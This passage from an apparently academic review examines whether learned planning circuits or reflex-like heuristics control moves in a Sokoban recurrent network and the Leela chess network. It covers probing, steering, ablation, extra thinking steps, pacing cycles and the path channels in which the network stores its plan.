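# Does a learned planning circuit control a game agent's behavior, or share it with reflexes?

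## The question, the two networks and how dependence on planning is measured

A game-playing program plans when it chooses a move by considering the moves that could follow it. Programmers have long built this ability in by hand. A typical chess engine, for example, has a search routine that tries out continuations and compares them. Some neural networks learn to represent their own future moves in training, without being given such a routine. They also learn many quick responses to whatever is on the board. Researchers don't yet know how much of the networks' play depends on the represented future moves and how much on the quick responses. They have studied this question mainly in two networks, one for the puzzle game Sokoban and one for chess.

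In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of levels around a trap. A box stands at the entrance of a corridor, next to a target, and the agent starts one square away from the box. Another box stands at the far end of the corridor, next to another target. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but loses the level, because the box then blocks the corridor and the agent cannot pull it back out to reach the far box. The winning push is just as easy to make. It moves the near box out of the way, without putting it on a target, so that the agent can enter the corridor and reach the far one.

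An agent could avoid this trap in two ways. It might represent the walk it is going to take down the corridor, and that representation might make it less likely to choose the push that blocks the walk. Or training might have left it with a rule of thumb that refers to no future move, such as leaving corridor entrances open while a box remains inside. A trained network's planning circuit, or planner, is the part that builds and revises a representation of future moves. A reflex is a learned response that the network computes from the current position without using any represented future moves; researchers also use the terms "heuristics" and "reactive policies". *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that could learn to play knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces, purely from what they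 look like on the board.

How control of an agent's behavior is split between planning and reflexes matters outside games because of an argument about mesa-optimizers. These are trained systems that themselves optimize for an objective, which may differ from the one they were trained on.

### Sokoban and its levels

The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right. When it moves into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. An episode ends when all four boxes are on targets or after about 120 steps. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

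Most wrong steps in a level can be undone. An agent that walks left instead of right can walk back, losing only time. Pushes are riskier, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. A state is critical if a wrong move there is irreversible and loses the level (or, in chess, the game). The corridor position is one example. Some levels contain several critical states and others hardly any, which greatly affects how to interpret a measurement of planning.

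During training, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, and earns 10 for finishing. It also loses a little at every step. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, set this penalty at 0.01, and Bush and colleagues kept it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use a penalty ten times as large. A clean 30-move solution therefore earns 13.7 points with the smaller penalty and 11 with the larger one. All three groups also discount later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so from 30 moves away the finishing bonus is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points. That is still four times the point available for plugging the corridor, so training does reward foresight.

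The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer and released in three grades. The unfiltered grade has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. The medium grade has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, all of which a weak network failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard grade has 3,332 levels that a stronger network failed to solve in ten attempts.

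The weak network in that procedure had a single recurrent layer, ran it once per move, and lost its memory after every move, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels. A single pass could include some look-ahead (the use of information about future moves in choosing the present one), but probably not much. A high score on these unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence of planning. The medium levels were selected to be ones where the memoryless approach fails, so a difference between planning and reflexes is more likely to show there.

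### The Sokoban network

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network made of standard parts, with no special structure for planning, would learn to plan. They designed the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM layer has a memory that holds two sets of 32 numbers for every square of the board, with one number per channel in each set. At each update, the layer computes new values for a square from the old values on that square and its immediate neighbors, together with an encoding of the current position. Learned gates control how much of the old values the layer keeps.

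The version that most studies examine, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. One run is a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so nine layer updates lie between seeing the board and moving. If *s* is the content of the memory, *i* the encoded position and *f* one pass through the three layers, then at time step *t*

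*s*ₜ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ).

After the last tick, a small fully connected network turns the memory into a score for each action and an estimate of future reward.

The formula includes the old state *s*ₜ₋₁, so whatever the network worked out before its last move is still available for the next one. The update uses mostly local information, so a route across the board would probably take several updates to form, although a pooling step also sends a summary of the whole board to every square. These features allow the network to plan but don't force it to.

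The DRC(3,3) is tiny by the standards of current AI. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1,285,125 parameters in their network, while Guez and colleagues reported 2,042,376 for theirs. After corresponding with Guez's group, Taufeeque's group confirmed that the two networks are of comparable size and attributed some of the published counts to a typographical error.

The training is model-free. Nobody supplies the rules of Sokoban in a form that the network could run forward, and no search program picks its moves. The agent plays, and the learning rule shifts the parameters in the direction

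(*g*ₜ − *v*ₜ) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action the agent took, π(*a*ₜ) the probability it gave that action, *g*ₜ the discounted reward that followed and *v*ₜ the reward it had expected. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely in similar situations, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. Nothing in the rule separates a good move that came from a plan from a good move that came from a reflex. Training strengthens whichever machinery produced it, and there is no reason in advance to expect only one kind.

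The studies do not all examine the same trained copy. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about 2 billion steps on small images of the board, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic grid. Both copies solve more than 97% of unfiltered test levels, but they may differ in how much they rely on the planner and on reflexes, so a figure measured on one may not hold for the other.

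### The chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations before each move. Jenner and colleagues study the policy network without the search. It takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move in one forward pass through its 15 layers, with no ticks and no memory of earlier computation. It has about 109 million parameters, some 85 times as many as the DRC, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word, so researchers can inspect the information it holds about a particular square. The original network also receives earlier positions of the game, but Jenner and colleagues finetuned a copy that receives only the current one.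 *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the copy's performance as equivalent. Unlike the DRC, Leela is trained on self-play games in which tree search, guided by a Leela network, chooses every move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. The policy network therefore learns from the choices of a real planner, and it could learn to reproduce many of them without learning to plan.

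### What counts as a plan

Guez and colleagues raised this possibility in general terms when they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planning process almost perfectly. They preferred to judge by behavior rather than by what happens inside the network. They proposed that an agent equipped with planning should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and play better when it has more time to think. These are sensible signs, but we cannot use them to tell whether a plan or a reflex chose a given move, since sufficiently good reflexes would pass as planning.

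Taufeeque and colleagues define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions, {*a*ₜ for all *t* > *t*₀}. They call a plan *causally represented* in the network if a simple model *m*, such as logistic regression, meets two requirements. First, given the network's present state *z*ₜ and a hypothetical later state of the game *s*ₖ, *m* must predict with sufficient accuracy the action the agent will take there: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) on average, for *k* > *t*. Second, when a researcher modifies *z*ₜ, the agent's later actions must change as *m* predicts. In the corridor level, *m* would have to predict from the network's activity, before the agent has moved, which way the agent will later push the far box, and altering that activity would have to change the push.

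*Search* is more demanding. In their definition, it means generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough. A network that drafts one plan and keeps revising it would have a causally represented plan but would not be searching.

Bush and colleagues characterize planning by three conditions. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They drop the older requirement of an explicit world model, a component that simulates the game, and accept any method of predicting consequences. The third condition concerns dependence on planning, but it is weak, because a plan that changes one move in fifty meets it just as a plan that settles every move does. An agent can therefore satisfy all three conditions even if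 its planner decides the action in only some states. Jenner and colleagues make a similar reservation about chess. They do not claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position, and they point out that human players also judge many positions without calculating.

### Reading, editing and removing a plan

Three techniques supply most of the evidence. One is the probe, a small, usually linear model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues train a probe to predict, from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a square, in which direction the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever will. The predictions for all the squares together form a map of the intended routes. As a control, they train the same kind of probe on the raw board, to check that the network, and not the probe, works out the directions. Even a very accurate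 probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because activations can contain information that has no effect on what the agent does.

Steering addresses that gap. The researcher edits the activations so that the network represents a different plan, then watches whether the agent behaves accordingly. Bush and colleagues add the probe's direction vector *w* to the activations *g* on a chosen square, *g*′ = *g* + *w*. Taufeeque and colleagues move the activations *h* only as far as they must for the probe *p* to reach a preset reading α:

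*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖².

If the probe's output is already α or more, the edit changes nothing. The edit's strength has to be chosen carefully, because a weak edit may have no effect and a strong one can make the agent act randomly. A successful edit shows that the plan *can* determine the move, but doesn't by itself show that it normally does, since an artificially strong signal might determine the move when the natural signal would not.

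Ablation removes or neutralizes part of a network to see what the rest can do without it. The crude method is to set the part's activity to zero, but a network that has never been in such a state may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use a gentler version in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same Sokoban network. They erase only what a channel has carried over from earlier time steps and let the network recompute it from the latest observation. This removes stored plans but spares whatever the network can work out afresh within one move, so it probably understates the effect of removing the whole planning circuit. In the chess network Leela, Jenner and colleagues use both zeroing and a related technique, activation patching, which overwrites the activity on one square with the activity from a slightly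 altered position. If Leela's choice of move then changes, that square held information the choice depended on.

### Four ways in which a plan and reflexes could share control

The planner might decide every move, with no contribution from reflexes. Planner and reflexes might divide the states between them, with the planner handling the corridor trap and reflexes handling the walk across an open floor. Or both might write into one shared plan, where reflexes make a quick draft, the planner revises it, and the agent acts on the result. The network might also compute a good plan but play something else because a reflex overrides it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* proposes this last arrangement for Leela, and its subtitle refers to learned priors that override look-ahead.

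These possibilities predict different outcomes when researchers interfere with the network.

| Arrangement | After an edit to the plan | After removal of the planning circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The planner decides every move | The agent follows the new plan in easy and critical states alike | Play collapses everywhere, easy moves included |
| Planner and reflexes divide the states | The agent follows the new plan in some kinds of state and ignores it in others | Moves get worse only in the planner's states |
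| Both feed one shared plan | The agent follows the new plan nearly everywhere | A rough draft remains and the agent follows it |
| A reflex overrules the plan | A probe reads the new plan, but the move stays the same | The move stays the same |

Editing the plan cannot by itself show whether the planner has full control or shares the plan with reflexes, because the agent acts on the plan's contents in both cases. Probing the plan during the early ticks can help. If reflexes produce a first draft, a probe should find sensible content almost immediately, before there has been time to extend or revise it. A more targeted ablation would also distinguish the two cases, by disabling the machinery that revises the plan while leaving the representation in place. If the plan is shared, the agent would keep playing, but only as short-sightedly as the draft.

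An overruled plan is easy to confuse with a division of states, because in both cases there are positions where editing the plan has no effect. The content of the plan in those positions distinguishes them. If a probe finds no plan, or one that recommends the move the agent makes anyway, a reflex chose the move by itself, as in a division of states. If the probe finds a clear plan for a different and better move, the plan was overruled.

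All of these tests work only where plan and reflex disagree. On an open floor with one box to fetch, both would send the agent toward the box, so its behavior doesn't reveal which arrangement the network uses. Ablation can also mislead when the planner chooses a move that a reflex would produce without it. Removing the planner would leave the move unchanged, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the planner had no part in it. An edit to the plan that sends the agent elsewhere would show that the planner does influence the move. Both an edit and a removal are therefore needed to establish whether a planning circuit controls behavior and whether it is indispensable. A single network may also use one arrangement in critical states and another in the rest.

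### Two measures of dependence

Even when the arrangement is clear, "how much" the agent depends on planning can mean at least two things. It can mean the share of moves that change when the planner is removed, or the drop in the number of levels the agent solves. These two measures can differ greatly.

An example with invented numbers shows how far measuring by moves and measuring by levels can differ. A level takes 30 moves, 3 of them in critical states, and the full network always solves it. Without the planner, the reflexes choose the same move in the 27 ordinary states and find the right move in each critical state with probability 0.6, independently of the others. At each position along the full network's solution, we compare the reflexes' move with the planner's. They match on 27 + 3 × 0.6 = 28.8 moves on average, or 96%. But the reflexes solve the level only if they get all three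 critical moves right, which has probability 0.6³, or about 22%. Removing the planner therefore changes 4% of the moves on average but lowers the chance of solving the level by about 78 percentage points.

For a level of *n* moves with *c* critical states and reflex accuracy *p*, the agreement is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)/*n* and the solve rate is *p*ᶜ. Each additional critical state therefore lowers the agreement slightly but multiplies the solve rate by *p*. Doubling the critical states in the example to six lowers agreement to 92% and the solve rate to below 5%. Better reflexes narrow the gap. With *p* = 0.9 and three critical states, agreement is 99% and the solve rate is 73%.

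A large share of changed moves can also overstate how much the agent's success depended on the plan. Many Sokoban levels allow the agent to walk around an obstacle on either side, or to deliver the boxes in a different order. Removing the planner might change half of all moves in such a level without preventing any solutions, if the changed moves are harmless.

Published results mix these units. Taufeeque and colleagues score their steering experiments move by move, as the fraction of cases in which the agent takes the intended action, whereas *Path Channels* scores its ablations by the drop in levels solved. Bush and colleagues count a steering attempt as a success only if the agent completes the level along the route they imposed. Jenner and colleagues test Leela on puzzles that have a single winning move, after discarding those that a weaker network can solve, so nearly all of their positions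 are critical and reflexes would suffice in few of them. The same network can have a planner that changes one move in twenty-five and a solve rate that collapses when that planner is ablated. Converting one figure into the other requires the number of critical states per level and the accuracy of the reflexes in those states, which cannot be determined from a solve rate alone.

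## Extra thinking time: who benefits, on which levels, and when in training

Before anyone had read a plan out of the Sokoban network, researchers tested it for planning by making it process the opening position several times before its first move. The extra passes would let a planner extend or correct an unfinished plan, but wouldn't help a reflex that is complete after the first pass. If an agent plays better after this delay, some of its play probably depends on computation that takes more than one pass.

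Guez and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on networks that had finished training. They replaced the agent's first actions, up to ten of them, with actions that did nothing, so the network kept processing an unchanged board. Later studies call each of these a thinking step. Five DRC networks each played the same 5,000 medium levels, and the extra steps improved their results by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC computes a strategy and refines it through a series of identical steps. Their test could not show what the extra steps changed inside the network.

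### What six thinking steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC(3,3). They report that six thinking steps, or 18 extra ticks, raise the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Their breakdown of levels by outcome implies an increase from 76.6% without thinking steps to 81.3% with six. The success rate drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

The net gain hides changes in both directions.

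| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, previously failed | 6.87% |
| Failed, previously solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

Thinking steps therefore let the network solve about 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail, but make it fail about 3% of those it would otherwise solve. They also tend to shorten solutions. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent normally walks back and forth several times before it starts pushing boxes, but after six thinking steps it goes straight to a box. In another, thinking steps lead to a slower solution with unnecessary backtracking.

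More thinking time can also make the agent fail, for reasons that are less clear. The network solves one larger level, from outside the training set, with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, the network still formed plans for the boxes but in some cases lost them after many steps. Similar forgetting might explain the failures on ordinary levels, since training never required the network to hold a plan while the agent stood still for so long.

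The agent's typical mistake on the rescued levels, when it has no thinking steps, is to put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on an average level. On one level, it first pushes a box one square to the right and then, while trying to deliver a second box, cuts a third off from its target. After six thinking steps, it delivers the second box first, which leaves room for the other two. Plugging the corridor is the same kind of mistake.

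These figures measure the value of extra computation, not how much of the agent's ordinary play depends on the plan. In about 9% of medium levels, thinking steps change whether the agent solves the level. In the other 91%, the planner may already have had enough time, or reflexes may have been sufficient, and the test gives the same result either way. The network already runs three ticks before every move, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. By then it has had more than 18 ticks on average. A planner that finishes in that time could decide every move in a level and still gain nothing from extra thinking time.

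Some of the gain from extra thinking time may not come from the planner. A thinking step runs the whole network, including any reflexes that need information from distant squares. Most of that information moves only a short way with each update, so extra steps could help those reflexes too. Running fewer ticks on ordinary moves would test more directly what the network's normal computation contributes, but the result would be hard to interpret because the network was trained with three ticks per move.

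### Which levels need more time

Levels with long solutions benefit most. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solves them, and the average length of the shortest solution rises with that number. They found the shortest solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm that first examines the positions that seem closest to a solution. Their version estimates closeness by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target.

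A* provides another measure of difficulty, the number of positions it examines before finding a solution. This number does not track how many thinking steps the network needs. Taufeeque and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the network works differently from A*, and it contributes to their low-confidence conclusion that the network doesn't search. The mismatch is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a search guided by better estimates would examine different positions, and different levels would be hard for it. They also allow that the network may search with another heuristic.

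Bush and colleagues varied how much thinking time the agent needs by building 80 corridor-trap levels at each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares). With the shortest corridor, the agent solves at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needs one thinking step at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. Twelve more squares of corridor therefore require three more thinking steps, or about nine ticks, which is roughly one tick for every one or two squares.

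The agent starts the corridor levels right beside the near box, so its first move may be fatal. On most ordinary levels, the network can compute while the agent walks to a box. The corridor levels don't give it this time, which is probably why delays have such a clear effect on them.

In levels with the longest corridor, the plan decoded by probes at first has the agent step straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Over the thinking steps, a route grows backward from the far box toward the entrance. When the route reaches the entrance, the planned push changes direction and moves the near box out of the way.

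This timing could come from a planner correcting a critical move, but also from a reflex. For example, a reflex might follow the rule of leaving a corridor entrance open while a box remains inside. To apply that rule, the network needs information at the entrance about the far end, and its mostly local updates take longer to carry that information through a longer corridor. The probe's readings favor the explanation that a plan grows during the extra time, but editing the represented route would be a stronger test.

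Extra time also helps on some boards larger than any in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that the network could play on larger boards, then tested it with 2 to 128 thinking steps on published collections of levels. Most collections gained a little from two to four thinking steps and nothing from more. On 61 small levels made for children, two thinking steps raised the success rate from 86.9% to 93.4%, a difference of only four levels. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the researchers report the best of several settings for each collection. However, the network solved one level only after 128 thinking steps.

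Extra thinking time does not overcome every kind of difficulty. In another test, the agent had to push boxes across the board through zig-zag lanes. It solved these levels on boards up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. On those, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

### How the plan changes during a delay

To follow the plan over time, researchers compare what a probe decodes at each moment with what the agent later does. They score the match with F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of predicted pushes that the agent makes, and recall (*R*), the share of the agent's pushes that the probe predicted.

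F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Bush and colleagues use macro F1, which is the average of separate F1 scores for the five possible answers on a square (the four directions and "never"). Without this averaging, a probe could score well by answering "never" everywhere, because the agent pushes no box off most squares.

In one experiment, researchers made the agent wait for five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. In all three layers, the decoded plan matched the later paths of the agent and the boxes better as the ticks went on. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in their network, both between the ticks of a single move and from one thinking step to the next. The plan decoded from their network also grew longer.

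A rising F1 means that the plan is getting closer to what the agent will eventually do, which may not be a good solution. An agent that followed a losing plan exactly would score 100%. But the agent also solves more levels over the same thinking steps in which F1 rises, which is evidence that its plans get better and not just more settled.

Some networks represent plans but can't use extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network that passes information through a fixed sequence of layers and keeps no memory between moves. Thinking steps can't help it because it repeats the same computation when the board is unchanged. It still solves 59.4% of medium levels, and a probe reads future box movements from it with an F1 of 84.5%. The plan forms across the layers within a single pass. So if thinking steps make no difference on a level, we can't conclude that an agent solved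 it by reflex.

DRC(1,1), a smaller recurrent network with one layer that runs once per move, benefits from thinking steps, and its decoded plans improve during them. Unlike in the DRC(3,3), the levels it solves with more thinking steps don't have longer solutions than those it solves with fewer. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for planning. The network keeps refining its plan, but it can only reach fairly short plans.

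### Pacing

In ordinary play nobody forces the agent to wait, and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has no action for waiting. Instead, the agent sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to its starting square without touching a box, which they call pacing. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and the board ends up unchanged, so one would expect training to eliminate pacing unless the agent gains something from it. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that pacing gives the network time to develop its plan.

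After merging overlapping cycles, they recorded 13,702 on the 50,000 medium validation levels, an average of at least one for every four levels. Most cycles start in the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is least developed and a hasty push can still make the level unsolvable.

The decoded plan fits the proposal. Plans normally improve fastest early in an episode, so Taufeeque and colleagues paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode. On hard levels, the plan's F1 is 51.1% at the start of a cycle, against 68.1% at steps outside cycles. It rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points outside them. The plan also grows faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step against 1.37. On medium levels, the F1 rises faster in both conditions, by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them.

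That pairing doesn't control for the quality of the plan. Plans at the start of a cycle are worse, so they have more room to improve, and they might have caught up just as quickly if the agent had walked somewhere useful. Pairing steps by plan quality as well as by time would show whether this matters. The average improvement is also small. At 0.96 points per step, a cycle of four steps would add about 4 points, while plans at the start of cycles trail the others by 17. If pacing saves levels, it probably does so by changing a few important squares, which would barely affect an average over the whole board.

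More direct evidence comes from giving the agent the thinking time it seems to lack. Six thinking steps at the start of an episode eliminate about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise occur in the first five steps, and about 60% in the DRC(1,1). Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced cycles that were about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more, so the walking itself evidently contributed little in those levels. The median solution of an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long, so in many cases the match may have covered most of the solution.

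Some cycles may still have a different cause. In a hand-built level with two equally good routes to a box, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. This counts as a cycle, but the agent may have started moving before its plan was settled, and the plan then changed. A delay would remove such reversals too, because the network could settle on a route before the agent moved.

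Taufeeque and colleagues obtained further evidence by training new copies of the network for 800 million steps with an added no-op, an action that does nothing. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1 points, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points, with three training runs at each value. If the agent paces to gain time, it should switch to no-ops when their penalty is smaller. If its cycles are accidents, a smaller penalty gives it no reason to wait.

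The smaller the penalty for a no-op, the more often the agent used it. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Some walking cycles remained, and the paper suggests these may be accidents. It describes the copies' performance as similar, although the share of medium levels solved ranged from 70% to 60%. This range is about twice the gain from six thinking steps, so the copies may differ in more than how they wait. Even so, the habit of spending extra time survived training, and no-ops replaced walking when their penalty was reduced. Both results would be hard to explain if the extra time had no value.

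The rewards also make pacing worthwhile only on certain levels. Suppose the agent can solve a level in 30 moves, placing boxes at moves 8, 15, 22 and 30. When it fails, it places only the first three and runs out of time at step 120. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount of 0.97, the discounted return from the start is 4.4 points if it solves the level and −1.2 if it fails. Pacing for four steps first subtracts 0.37 points and multiplies the value of everything afterward by 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. If the agent would otherwise solve the level half the time, pacing is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 61%. If the chance is already 77%, pacing has to raise it above 91%.

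Six thinking steps raise the success rate on medium levels by less than 5 percentage points on average. Pacing before every medium level would therefore lower the agent's reward in this example, even though the agent would solve more levels. Pacing increases reward on levels where the extra time makes a large difference, so training should favor an agent that paces selectively.

Researchers don't yet know what triggers a cycle. It might be the incomplete plan itself, or a reflex that responds to the look of boards that have often been difficult. A reflex of that kind would control when the planner gets more time, but not how the planner uses it. The low F1 at the start of cycles fits either trigger, since boards that look difficult probably also take longer to plan for. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to test whether the network represents that the agent is currently pacing. The probe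 reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network doesn't seem to represent pacing clearly.

### When the benefit appears in training

To find the origin of the benefit, Bush and colleagues studied the first 50 million of their network's 250 million training steps. They saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every million steps. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes and measured how well these could read the agent's plan. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with five.

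Across checkpoints, the quality of the agent's plan representation correlates strongly with the number of levels it newly solves when given thinking steps. The agent begins to benefit reliably from these steps only once the representation is reasonably well developed. The number of newly solved levels also rises with the improvement in the plan between the first and fifteenth extra tick. This improvement matches the proposed mechanism more closely because it reflects what the network does with the extra time, not just what it represents.

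However, the correlation comes from successive copies of one network, and almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two abilities could rise together without any causal connection. Comparing many separately trained networks after the same number of steps would better show whether those with better plans also gain more from extra thinking time. The count of newly solved levels also leaves out levels that the network solves without extra thinking time but fails with it. In the finished network of Taufeeque and colleagues, ignoring these losses would raise the measured gain from 4.6 points to 6.9.

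Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit over a much longer training run of 2 billion steps, measuring it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none. Most of the benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps, and it grows a little more until about 200 million. After that, it holds steady on hard levels and slowly declines on medium ones.

The decline suggests the early correlation doesn't last. Bush and colleagues found that their network's plan representation was somewhat better at the end of training than after 50 million steps. If their network behaves like the other one, its plans continue to improve while the benefit of extra thinking time on medium levels shrinks. A small benefit late in training would then be a poor indicator of how well the network plans.

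### Why the benefit declines on medium levels

The benefit of thinking steps on medium levels may decline partly because the agent fails fewer of these levels as it trains. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues fails 52.1% of them after 100 million training steps and 23.4% after 2 billion. If thinking steps always turned the same share of failures into successes and never caused a new failure, their benefit would fall by more than half. The agent presumably still fails more of the hard levels, which would explain why the benefit persists there. The slow decline on medium levels could therefore occur even if thinking steps solved a constant or growing share of the levels the agent would otherwise fail.

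Another possibility is that the DRC, which trained far longer than the weak network that failed the medium levels, now solves many of them by reflex. Even without memory between moves, the ResNet's success on medium levels rises from 18.6% after 100 million training steps to 59.4% after 2 billion. But the ResNet also represents a long plan, so its improvement may come from faster planning. The DRC's planner could likewise have learned to finish within the ordinary ticks. Thinking steps would then lose their value, even though the agent still depended on the plan as much as before.

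Taufeeque and colleagues favor a different explanation, which they present as speculation, that the network develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels and so becomes less short-sighted by default. Forced thinking steps would then add less, because the agent already takes time where it needs it. The pacing results partly support this, since the finished agent paces on medium levels and forced thinking steps replace most of its early cycles. But the explanation also requires that pacing became more frequent or better targeted as the benefit declined, which results from finished networks can't show. Counting cycles at successive checkpoints would test this.

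A fuller experiment could distinguish learned waiting from both reflexes and faster planning. It would use medium levels that the network fails after 200 million training steps, solves at that stage if given thinking steps, and solves without them at the end of training. Tracking the same levels throughout removes the effect of having fewer failures left to rescue. Researchers would count cycles on these levels at later checkpoints, then run two tests on the finished network. The first would block pacing by replacing the first step of each cycle with the agent's next-preferred action, with the same replacement at other steps as a control. The second would remove the planning circuit.

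| What training changed | Pacing on these levels | Success with pacing blocked | Success without the planning circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes took over | Rare | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The agent learned when to wait | Common | Falls | Falls |
| The planner became faster | Rare | Unchanged | Falls |

Blocking the cycles would show whether the agent depends on pacing, but only removing the planning circuit can distinguish reflexes from a faster planner. The agent may have come to solve some levels by reflex while still needing to wait on others, so researchers would need to compare the results level by level.

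## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) searched the learned weights of the DRC(3,3), whose pacing the group had studied earlier, for the computations that improve its plan during extra ticks. Measuring how much the plan improves doesn't reveal these computations. In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they reported that the network sketches short pieces of route at the boxes, the targets and the agent, lengthens them until they meet, and removes pieces that run into obstacles. These details show where a quick response to the board could change the plan, which matters for how planning and reflexes share control.

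### Where the network stores the plan

The three layers have 96 channels in total. Each channel outputs one activation per square, so researchers can display its output as a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 maps by eye and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What the activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
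| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, on the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, on every square | 4 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The path channels are the 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. If the network plans to push a box two squares to the right and then down, a "right" channel is active on the box's square and the next one, and a "down" channel is active on the square where the box turns. The route consists of neighboring squares, each marked with the direction to the next, so no part of the network needs to list the moves in order.

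The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Each direction has several channels partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent steps 10 to 50. Together they predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. AUC is the probability that a channel gives a stronger signal on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't.

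Separate short-term and long-term channels let the network plan two different moves on the same square. Suppose one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down. The long-term "down" channel holds the later move, while the short-term "right" activation keeps the short-term "down" channel switched off. Once the first box has passed, that suppression ends and the "down" move transfers to the short-term channel.

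### How a route grows

The encoder, which turns the image of the board into input for the layers, produces the first pieces of the route. Its weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square. Some of these kernels detect a box, a target or the agent a few squares away. They mark squares forward from a box or the agent, in the direction of travel, and backward from a target. For example, a "right" channel becomes active on squares to the left of a target, because a box moving right would arrive from there.

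Other kernels in the recurrent layers lengthen these pieces. A linear extension kernel copies an activation to the next square in the same direction. A turn extension kernel copies it into a channel for another direction, which adds a corner. Both can extend a route forward from a box or backward from a target. The linear kernels have larger weights, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, because the weights encode how each move changes a position.

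A kernel in the recurrent layers covers only 3×3 squares, so one update extends a route by one square. But every layer has its own version of the plan, so a route can grow by several squares per tick. On one 20×20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick. That is about two squares per tick, counting the squares the encoder marks immediately, and is close to the rate estimated from the corridor levels.

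The extension kernels would also extend a route past its target or into a wall. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative activation on those squares.

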